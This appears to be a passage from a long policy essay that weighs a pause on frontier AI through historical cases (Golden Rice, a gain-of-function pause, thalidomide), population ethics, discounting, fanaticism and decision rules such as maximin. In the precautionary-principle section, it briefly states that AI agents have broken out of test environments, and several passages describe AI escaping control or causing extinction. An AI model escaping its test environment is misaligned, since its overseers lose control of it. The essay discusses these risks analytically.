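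Both explanations are probably partly right, and they overlap. Breeders need field trials to find and fix stunted growth, and strict rules slow those trials. Legal delay is clearer in the Philippines, which approved commercial growing in 2021 before a court stopped it in 2024. By then, regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had reviewed the rice without finding a safety problem, so the delay probably prevented little or no harm to health. The figure of 1.4 million is best read as what India lost by not having a good version of the rice, and it is still unknown how much of that loss the opponents caused.

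### A pause on making viruses more dangerous

*Gain-of-function research* changes an organism so that it can do something new. In 2012 two teams published studies in which they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. They wanted to know which mutations might let the virus spread between people. Critics feared that such a virus could escape or that terrorists could copy it. At the start of that year, flu researchers had already agreed to stop this work for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year.

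After several accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) exempted research urgently needed for public health or national security and most tests of naturally occurring viruses. The process was "intended to take 12 months," according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), but it took 38. People who fear that a six-month AI pause would last much longer can cite both of these halts, though both ended.

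Very little research stopped. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions. For comparison, one institute within NIH issued 1,008 grants in 2013 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service. The flu researcher Yoshihiro Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. KBIA (2014) reported that another researcher said her stop-work order even covered monitoring of circulating flu viruses, which the government had said should generally continue.

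Whether the pause delayed any vaccines depends on whether this research helps to make them. The US Government Accountability Office's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports interviews with eight experts, four of whom thought the research had helped in developing vaccines and treatments, while the other four disagreed. The pause could therefore have caused almost no delay, or a delay that nobody has been able to trace.

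The pause's benefits are just as unclear. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an accident or outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research. But one of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the research had caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and another thought a laboratory accident was possible. Since experts can't agree on what caused a pandemic that killed millions of people, they are unlikely to be able to count the disasters that a pause prevented.

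The pause did produce a careful review. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes an eight-month study that compared work on altered viruses with work on natural strains to isolate the risk added by the alterations. The full assessment was 1,000 pages long. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and adopted eight criteria for funding, including that there be no equally effective method with less risk.

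The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called the new guidance "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. He pointed out that researchers could always meet the criterion that no safer method be available by asking a question that only the dangerous experiment can answer, such as whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins would have liked to see the new system working before the pause ended.

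Three years of deliberation didn't settle the matter. NIH suspended funding again in 2025, and in July 2026 the government announced a policy that prohibits federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research." The policy still allows some borderline projects after extra review (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear that its vague wording will confuse people (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). An AI pause that ended only when experts agreed on the danger could last a very long time.

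### Thalidomide and drug lag

A drug regulator can approve a harmful drug or hold back a useful one. Thalidomide is the best-known example of the first mistake. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It injured more than 10,000 babies, many of whom had missing or deformed limbs, before the company withdrew it in November 1961.

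An American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and kept asking for better evidence, largely because of reports of nerve damage in adults. She had no evidence then that the drug caused birth defects, but her questions held it up for 14 months, and by then doctors abroad had discovered that it did. The FDA counted 17 injured babies in the United States, where the company had handed out samples. West Germany, with less than a third of the US population, had several thousand, so general sale in America could have injured more than 10,000.

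We can estimate the harm that Frances Kelsey prevented by delaying thalidomide's approval in the United States, but only because other countries allowed the drug to be sold.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work. Within a decade, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a gap that became known as *drug lag*. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. The law can't explain the whole drop, because drug companies were finding fewer new medicines in other countries too. Americans also avoided some harm by not having practolol, a heart drug used in Britain that damaged some patients' eyes. Its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

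Better evidence came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on very pessimistic assumptions, drugs that later proved unsafe took about 56,000 years of life. So the FDA had probably been too slow before. Officials had reason to be slow because everyone would hear about it if they approved another drug like thalidomide, while patients who die waiting may never learn that a drug could have saved them.

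An AI company has different incentives from a drug regulator because it earns money from a new model as soon as it releases one and would bear only a small part of the harm from a worldwide disaster. So someone who thinks drug regulators are too cautious can still believe that AI companies are not cautious enough.

### What history leaves out

The costs of caution are easier to find afterward than the benefits. Suppose a certain kind of research has a 0.1 percent chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 7 million people. Stopping all of it for three years would save about 21,000 lives on average. But there is a 99.7 percent chance that no such pandemic would have started in those three years, in which case historians will find only complaints from virologists and a delayed vaccine. If they judge the halt by what they can document, they will call it a waste even though it was a good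 decision.

People also choose examples that support their side. Critics of caution cite Golden Rice, while its defenders cite asbestos and leaded gasoline, whose dangers some doctors recognized decades before governments acted. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review of 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. The reviewers found only four in which the danger was clearly unreal and the precautions had been unnecessary. That doesn't mean the other 84 precautions were worth their cost. In many of those cases the danger was real or scientists still disputed it, but even a real danger can be too small to justify an expensive response.

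None of the five cases involved a serious risk of human extinction, and past survival is a poor guide to such a risk. If ten technologies each had a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60 percent. The survivors would see ten frightening predictions that never came true, just as they would if all ten technologies had been harmless.

The historical record contains some evidence about smaller disasters, because people survive those. If new technologies often came close to ending civilization, we would expect a few to have killed a tenth of humanity, and none has. This is a fair reason to doubt that new technologies in general are extremely dangerous, but a weaker reason to doubt the danger of machines more capable than people, because nobody has built one before.

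Thalidomide also differs from AI in how far the harm could spread. Americans could see the harm the drug did in Germany and keep it out of their own pharmacies. If one country launched an AI that killed everyone, a country that had waited would see the harm too late to protect itself.

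## Does the value of future generations outweigh any cost of delay?

Most of the calculations so far gave little or no weight to people who don't exist yet. If humanity survives, those people could vastly outnumber us. Bostrom (2003) found that, on the impersonal view, which counts their lives as fully as our own, a slightly better chance of survival is worth a very long delay.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

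Bostrom starts with the starlight that delay wastes, since stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people who live for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than 10 trillion lives. If computers could run human minds, his estimate rises to roughly 10²⁹ lives per second, because a star might power 10⁴² operations a second and a brain needs about 10¹⁷.

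Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry. But extinction would forfeit the whole future, while a delay forfeits only a small part of it. Suppose the future would last *T* years and each year would be about equally valuable. A delay of *d* years loses *d*/*T* of that value, and lowering the probability of extinction by Δp saves Δp of it. The loss equals the gain when

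*d* = Δp × *T*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million years. The number of people around each star makes no difference, because it multiplies the loss from delay and the gain from lower risk equally.

By the same formula, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a billion. The threshold was about 0.75 percentage points, or 7.5 million times as high, when only the deaths of people now alive were counted. On the impersonal view, then, the harm from delay hardly matters, and whether to pause depends almost entirely on whether a pause makes extinction more or less likely. A pause that raised the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would do as much harm as a delay of 10,000 years.

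The reduction also has to last. A pause that merely postponed extinction by a year would save one year out of a billion.

### Whose lives count

The philosopher David Thorstad opens *High risk, low reward* (2023) with Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have followed.

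People who hold a person-affecting view can reply that nobody suffers by never being born. On that view, Bostrom wrote in 2003, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each existing life, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. He added that people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a spacefaring civilization, in which case they should want speed as well as safety. In 2026, he modeled when to launch superintelligence given the conflict between the two.

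There are positions in between. Extinction would end every culture and leave everyone's projects unfinished, and many people care about that without counting possible lives one by one. If someone thinks these losses make extinction ten times as bad as the deaths alone, the threshold for a one-year pause falls from 0.75 points to 0.075, still far above one in a billion.

The impersonal view might also count little as lost if AIs killed us and then led worthwhile lives across the galaxy, a consequence many supporters of a pause would dislike. Bostrom's concern in 2003 was the loss of intelligent life that began on Earth, and his larger estimate counts minds that run on computers. Barnett, who thinks the future of AIs matters too, could use this against a pause, but he would need to be nearly certain that their lives would be worthwhile. If there is an even chance that they would be worthless,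 reducing the risk by one percentage point is still worth 5 million years of delay.

### Discounting future lives

The figure of 10 million years depends on valuing a life in the distant future equally with a life now. At a yearly discount rate of ρ, an endless series of equally good years is worth 1/ρ years today. At a rate of 1 percent, a billion-year future is therefore worth about 100 years today, and one percentage point of risk is worth only one year.

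| Discount rate | Value of a billion-year future today | Delay worth accepting for one point less risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 billion years | 10 million years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 1 year |
| 3% | 33 years | 4 months |

These delays are somewhat underestimated because the calculation gives no value to life during the pause. If life during the pause is half as good as life afterward, they roughly double. Even so, raising the discount rate from zero to 0.1 percent shortens the acceptable delay by a factor of a million. Bostrom writes that some discounting would not change his conclusion, but he is referring to his claim that delay wastes enormous value. Even a very low constant discount rate is enough to undo his argument for accepting a 10-million-year delay to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

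Whether to discount the future depends on the reason for doing it. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it and partly because later generations will probably be richer, but neither reason implies that a later life matters less. With a pure preference for earlier lives of 3 percent a year, one death today counts as much as about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now, which few people would defend as a moral judgment.

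A better reason is that future people may never exist. The economist Nicholas Stern used a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent as a discount rate in his review of climate policy for the British government. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally likely. Humanity's expected future is then either 1,000 or 10,000 years, or 5,500 on average. A constant yearly risk of about 0.018 percent would give the same average, so the right discount rate is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

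### If the danger never ends

Thorstad shows that a high risk of extinction can make preventing any one catastrophe less valuable. He doesn't dispute the impersonal view or the use of expected value. In his simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals the value of four centuries at a risk of 20 percent and 999 centuries at 0.1 percent.

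Suppose people remove a fraction *f* of this century's risk. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting the present century. The gain is

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

If every century carries the same risk, halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, because the people it saves face the same danger in the next one. At a risk of 20 percent per century, a reduction of one percentage point is worth five years instead of 10 million.

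Five years is still more than a one-year pause would lose. Even a pause that wasted the whole year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.2 points. Thorstad's argument refutes the claim that the loss from delay is negligible, but it doesn't show that the loss is too large to justify a pause.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one helps the case for delay only if the risk is low. Thorstad considers a model in which a century's value grows with the square of the time that has passed. In that model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 50,000 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.2 percent per century, but only 4.5 if it is 20 percent.

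Many people who think today's risk is high expect it to fall soon. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the *time of perils*, when a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives the period, it is safe. If the risk is 20 percent in each of the next two centuries and 0.1 percent in each century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) If the perils last 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. For a reduction of one percentage point to be worth 10 million years again, the perils would have to end with this century, and the later risk would have to be about one in 10 million per century.

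Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a drop in risk. People may become wiser and more united, but several countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population. A world government would act for at most 20 times as many people as each of these does, which is not enough to explain the necessary fall. He takes Aschenbrenner's early model more seriously. In that model, richer societies spend more on safety, but Thorstad objects that it ties danger to consumption, whereas the danger from AI and engineered diseases comes from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later version ties danger to technology, but still depends on governments responding sensibly.

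A footnote sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils. Readers complained about this in the discussion below Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper. One thought AI was the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another replied that it was wishful thinking to expect AI to remove nearly all risk forever, and that permanently halving a 20 percent risk per century would raise the value of the future from four centuries to only nine. Wei Dai, another commenter, asked what could still give an advanced civilization a 10 percent chance of extinction every century once it had defenses against every known danger. He guessed there was perhaps a 20 percent chance that a threat with no workable defense exists.

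Dai's argument seems stronger than the appeal to wisdom, because a civilization that had run out of new technologies to invent would face no more surprises from them. But it also gives a reason against a pause. If safe AI would end the other dangers, a pause prolongs them. In the earlier example, this added 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is a million times the reduction that Bostrom's formula requires.

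### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A billion-year future can dominate the calculation even if we aren't confident it will happen. A one-in-a-million chance of it is worth 1,000 years in expectation. Critics find it absurd to base present decisions on such remote possibilities.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid this. Imagine that you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9 percent, and you accept. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability below one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

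There are three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade. Beckstead and Thomas call this *recklessness*, since it means giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a big enough prize.
- Refuse one of the trades, however large the prize. This is *timidity*, because it lets a very small increase in risk outweigh an unlimited gain.
- Hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

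Anyone who maximizes expected value and sets no limit on how valuable an outcome can be must be reckless. A limit on value, like the ceiling on utility in Jones's models, leads to timidity.

Recklessness is also called *fanaticism*. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) illustrates it with a choice between two ways of giving $2,000 to charity. One gift pays for bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria. The other pays for research into a strange form of matter that might, with some minuscule probability, support infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, however small its chance of success. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research seems intuitively wrong to him, but he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

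One problem with the alternatives is that they can make the value of helping someone depend on people we can't affect. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, the importance of helping people in poverty depends on how many good lives there have been in remote galaxies. If there were enough such lives, the world might already be so close to the limit that helping hundreds of millions of people would achieve almost nothing, which seems plainly wrong. Wilkinson also doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

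The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some cutoff, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the result then depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. That risk can be divided into millions of slightly different ways it might happen, each so improbable that the rule would ignore it, and so the rule would ignore the whole risk. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes, except to break ties. A 5 percent risk of extinction then counts under any reasonable cutoff.

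The repaired rule also doesn't let us dismiss a pause that lowers a 5 percent risk of extinction by only one in a billion, because extinction remains likely enough to count with or without the pause. To dismiss that pause, we would have to ignore small chances of *making a difference*. But a government that did this could reject a thousand safety measures because each removed only a thousandth of a 5 percent risk, even though together they would remove all of it.

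### The dismal theorem

Economists faced a similar problem with climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that the worst outcomes can dominate a cost-benefit analysis even when they are very unlikely. Analysts have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they must also estimate how far off their best guess might be. Allowing for this uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve implies, and their probability shrinks only slowly as they get worse. These outcomes also carry more weight because each further loss hurts more as people approach ruin.

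In Weitzman's model, as outcomes get worse, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so there is no limit to how much people should give up today for one more unit of future consumption. He called this result the *dismal theorem*. An analyst can make the amount finite by leaving out the worst outcomes, but its size then depends on the cutoff.

Weitzman himself sets a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay for civilization to survive. Suppose its survival is worth 1,000 times a person's current consumption and γ is 2. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, utility is 1,001 − 1/*c*, or 1,000 today. A 0.5 percent chance of losing everything lowers expected utility to 995, the same as consuming one sixth of today's level, so people should pay up to 83 percent of their consumption to remove the danger. If survival is worth only 100 times current consumption,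 the limit is 33 percent. Nobody knows which value of survival is right, and Weitzman warned that the answer depends on it.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a smaller *k* makes ruin more likely, expected utility is finite as long as γ is less than *k* + 2. The infinite result requires either high risk aversion or a very high chance of ruin, and the loss must also grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds that last assumption unrealistic. A society that accepted that assumption would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10²⁰.

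Weitzman anticipated part of this reply, arguing that capping the loss only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap. But Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. A huge expected loss is no reason to adopt a measure that can't reduce it, and the measure may carry extreme risks of its own.

For AI, Nordhaus seems right that the loss from extinction need not be treated as infinite. Jones assigns extinction a utility of zero, which is very bad but finite, and still finds that large sacrifices to avoid it are justified. Weitzman is right that analysts shouldn't round a small probability down to zero just because they can't measure it. He included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes, though in 2009 he considered climate change much more worrying.

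### One in a billion and one in twenty

The objection to tiny probabilities is strong against some arguments for a pause but very weak against others. Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, so that a one-year pause would result in 62 million deaths. The table shows how bad extinction has to be, compared with the deaths of everyone now alive, for the pause to be worthwhile.

| Reduction in extinction risk | Expected deaths avoided among people now alive | How many times as bad as those deaths extinction must be |
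|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 7.5 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 7.5 |
| 1 point | 80 million | 0.75 |

A pause that lowers the risk by one in a billion saves eight people now alive, on average, but leads to 62 million deaths. Only an enormous number of possible future lives could justify such a pause, and anyone who rejects fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good outweighs any certain benefit, can reasonably oppose it.

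If the risk of extinction is one in twenty and a pause removes a fifth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point. The pause then saves more people now alive than die because of the delay, and counting future generations strengthens the case. If the risk falls by only 0.1 points, the pause is justified only if extinction is several times as bad as the deaths it causes, but anyone who shares Parfit's judgment about the two wars would accept that. Acting on a one-in-twenty risk is not fanatical, since people routinely insure their homes against much less likely fires.

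An opponent of a pause who thinks the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent can't dismiss it as remote. Opponents can still argue that a pause wouldn't reduce the risk, or that the true risk is far lower.

### Effects nobody can foresee

A pause would also change the distant future in ways that have little to do with the risk it was meant to reduce. Enforcing it through inspections might teach rival countries to cooperate, or give some government the means to watch everyone permanently. By the time development resumed, wiser people might be in charge of it, or a dictatorship might have caught up. Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for our inability to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad.

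We can easily set aside some unknown effects because we have no more reason to expect harm than benefit. For example, leaving home a minute later may change whom you meet and, eventually, which people are born. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes this from *complex* cluelessness, in which we have reasons to expect both harm and benefit but no good way to weigh them. The effects of a pause on surveillance and the balance of power are examples of complex cluelessness.

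Suppose a pause lowers the risk of extinction from AI by 0.5 percentage points, while its other effects could raise or lower existential risk by as much as one point. If both directions are equally likely, the expected reduction is still 0.5 points. If we can't say how likely each direction is, the overall effect could range from a reduction of 1.5 points to an increase of 0.5. On Bostrom's scale, where one point of risk is equivalent to 10 million years of delay, that range runs from a gain of 15 million years to a loss of 5 million.

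Cluelessness is a bigger problem the more weight someone gives the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, effects 200 years away count for less than 0.3 percent of their size, so it hardly matters that nobody can predict them. At a rate of zero they count in full, so someone who appeals to the next billion years to dismiss the cost of a pause also has to consider how else the pause might affect that future.

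Supporters of a pause can answer that extinction is unusual because we know its long-run effect: an extinct species stays extinct. That is a good reason to care about preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that a pause would prevent it. Cluelessness doesn't help opponents either, because developing AI at full speed would change the distant future at least as much as a pause would, and nobody can foresee those effects any better.

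## How should one decide without reliable probabilities?

When nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, governments can't calculate the expected value of a pause, but they still have to decide whether to impose one. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases, some of which need no probabilities and others only a range. An invented example shows when the rules agree.

### One table and several rules

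The table gives payoffs in arbitrary units for continuing AI development and for pausing it.

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Pause | 90 | 60 |

If AI is safe, a pause only delays its benefits, a loss of 10 units. If AI is dangerous, continuing ends in catastrophe, while a pause gives researchers time to prevent most of the harm.

Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. Continuing has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*), and pausing has one of 90(1 − *p*) + 60*p*. Continuing is better only if

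100 − 100*p* > 90 − 30*p*,

which means that *p* must be below one in seven, or about 14 percent.

Under the *maximin* rule, which does not use *p*, you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The worst outcome is 0 for continuing and 60 for pausing, so you pause.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the payoff you get and the best one you could have had if you had known the truth. Pausing has a regret of 10 if AI is safe, and continuing has a regret of 60 if AI is dangerous, so you would pause under this rule too.

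According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, but the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases. Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, while minimax regret compares them by how far each could fall short of the best achievable outcome in the same circumstances. Climate researchers use minimax regret to assess policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derived policies from 100 published model structures and looked for the one with the smallest maximum regret. As its title indicates, guarding against the wrong model led to faster cuts in emissions.

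Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 for people who can give a range of probabilities but no single figure. For each option, we find the lowest expected value that any probability in the range gives, then choose the option whose lowest value is highest. If we know only that *p* lies between 1 and 30 percent, the lowest expected value is 70 for continuing and 81 for pausing, so we pause. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys this and other models of beliefs that no single probability can express.

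In this table, both options have their lowest value at 30 percent because a higher risk makes both worse. The low end of the range wouldn't affect the choice even if everyone agreed that the risk might be as low as 0.01 percent. Lowering the top of the range to 10 percent would reverse the choice, because continuing would then be worth at least 90 and pausing at least 87.

### Small changes that reverse the choice

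All three rules favor pausing here, but only because, with these payoffs, a pause sacrifices little if AI is safe and is effective if AI is dangerous. Suppose instead that the pause is a long ban that yields only 20 if AI is safe, or that it leaves the danger in place and so yields 0 if AI is dangerous.

| Rule | Original table | Long ban (20 if AI is safe) | Useless pause (0 if AI is dangerous) |
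|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Continue if *p* is below 14% | Continue if *p* is below 57% | Continue |
| Maximin | Pause | Pause | No answer |
| Minimax regret | Pause | Continue | Continue |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1–30% | Pause | Continue | Continue |

The largest regret is 80 for the long ban and 60 for continuing, so minimax regret favors continuing. Maximin still favors the ban because its worst outcome is 20, compared with 0 for continuing.

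With the useless pause, pausing and continuing both have a worst case of 0, so maximin can't choose between them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a step that solves this. Before applying any rule, one should discard every option that is never better than some other option and is sometimes worse than it. This removes the useless pause and leaves only continuing. They write that there is no single best way to choose among the options that survive this step.

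But even a pause that fails to prevent the catastrophe gives people a little more time before it. If that time is worth 1 unit, the worst case for pausing is 1 instead of 0, and maximin favors pausing again. Maximin would favor pausing even if it yielded only 1 unit when AI is safe, which would mean giving up 99 units if AI is safe to gain 1 if it isn't. Someone who finds this absurd can't accept maximin as a general rule.

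The result also depends on which possibilities the table includes. Suppose a careless rival might overtake any country that stops, so pausing yields 0 and continuing yields 100. If we add this case to the original table, the largest regret from pausing becomes 100, and minimax regret favors continuing. Maximin again produces a tie. If the rival would use its AI to set up a permanent tyranny worse than extinction, so pausing yields −50, maximin favors continuing too.

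This happens in real discussions of a pause. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists what could go wrong with a proposed treaty to halt frontier AI. On its list, wrongly refusing to sign results in human extinction, while countries that wrongly agree to halt may forgo benefits or fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. Maximin favors the treaty given that list. But if the list included the chance that a country outside the treaty builds a dangerous AI, extinction would be the worst case whether or not countries signed, and maximin would no longer favor signing.

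Such additions change expected value much less. If the chance of the careless rival is 1 percent, including it lowers the expected value of pausing by at most 0.9 units. Under maximin or minimax regret, it counts as much as any other listed possibility, however unlikely it is.

Regret can even depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the options also include a crash program that would hand the armed forces to AI, with a payoff of 180 if AI is safe and −50 if it is dangerous. The largest regret is then 110 for the crash program, 90 for pausing and 80 for continuing. The rule now favors continuing, although it favored pausing without the crash program. This violates the common requirement for rational choice that acceptable options remain acceptable when other options are removed (Stewart 2025, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*).

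If we treat every possibility as equally likely, our decision can depend on how we divide up the possibilities, even when nothing about AI has changed. In the original table, continuing is worth 50 and pausing 75. But if we divide "AI is safe" into seven cases, such as seven different rates of growth, danger becomes one possibility in eight, or 12.5 percent, and continuing is better.

### The precautionary principle

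People who want strict limits on a new technology often appeal to the *precautionary principle*. In its weak form, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applied to the environment, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In its strong form, nobody may go ahead with an activity until they understand its possible harms.

The weak form of the precautionary principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore AI catastrophes until somebody proves they will happen. It isn't enough to justify a pause, though, because it covers only cost-effective measures, and whether a pause is one is in dispute. The strong form would stop frontier training immediately and might never allow it again.

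In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing, because there are risks on all sides. Closing Japan's nuclear reactors after Fukushima was a precaution against accidents, but it probably killed people by making them use less electricity. Similarly, a pause on AI could leave people to die of diseases that AI would have cured. *Radical Optionality* adds that strict rules may drive AI development to countries with less oversight. The strong principle therefore forbids both pausing AI and continuing to develop it.

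Supporters of the precautionary principle can limit it to catastrophes, so that it doesn't forbid a pause merely for slowing growth. But an opponent can always imagine a catastrophe that a pause might cause, such as a war over its enforcement, so the principle needs some way to exclude far-fetched scenarios. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, writes that scholars who work on it agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it justifies precaution.

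The threat of an AI escaping human control is more clearly realistic than it was a few years ago, since AI agents have already broken out of test environments. A careless rival taking the lead during a pause is also a realistic threat. Deciding that a threat is realistic means judging that its probability isn't too small to matter, so applying the precautionary principle still requires a rough idea of the probabilities, which the principle was meant to make unnecessary.

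Philosophers have also had trouble stating the principle exactly. Martin Peterson proved that some precise versions conflict with other reasonable principles, and critics replied that his proofs assumed too much about what people can compare. Stewart extends the proofs to cases in which people can't rank all the probabilities or outcomes, and uses slowing AI research as one example of a hard decision.

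One of these versions rules out any option that is more likely than another to lead to catastrophe, and allows either option if both are equally likely to. Suppose two kinds of pause each leave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 70 percent chance of a boom and a 25 percent chance of a recession, and the second has the reverse. The first is obviously better, but the principle allows either.

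That problem is easy to fix, because supporters can let ordinary costs and benefits decide between equally dangerous options. The rest of the principle is harder to defend, because it requires giving up any amount of medical progress to avoid the slightest increase in the chance of catastrophe, which is the opposite mistake from fanaticism. A usable principle has to permit some trade between safety and other goods, and someone has to decide how much.

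### When maximin makes sense

Some philosophers use maximin only in special circumstances. Sunstein discusses one such proposal, by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *‘We simply do not know’*. Gardiner asks us to choose between two options. With option A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. With option B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, option B seems clearly better, as maximin implies.

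Gardiner takes his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The rule is appropriate when

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees them;
- the other options could have unacceptable results.

Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible. He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates. Sunstein says the crops now look like a badly dated example, and the dispute over Golden Rice supports him.

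AI seems to meet the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable. Informed people's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 range from about 0.1 to 20 percent. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

Extinction is certainly unacceptable, but Rawls had in mind a choice in which the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum. A pause doesn't guarantee one, because researchers might learn too little during it or a rival might keep developing AI. In Gardiner's example, the equivalent would be discovering that you could also be shot under option B.

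Whether people care little about the gains depends on which gains we mean. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's well-being by only a sixth, which comes close to meeting the condition. Longer and healthier lives are different, and someone with a fatal disease may care about little else. The length of the pause matters too. RAND's *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* estimates that a country giving up AI agents altogether would need other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to compensate. A pause of a few months would forfeit far less.

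Gardiner's conditions therefore give some support to a short pause that includes safety research and doesn't let a careless rival take the lead. They give very little support to an indefinite ban, because it would sacrifice gains people care about a great deal.

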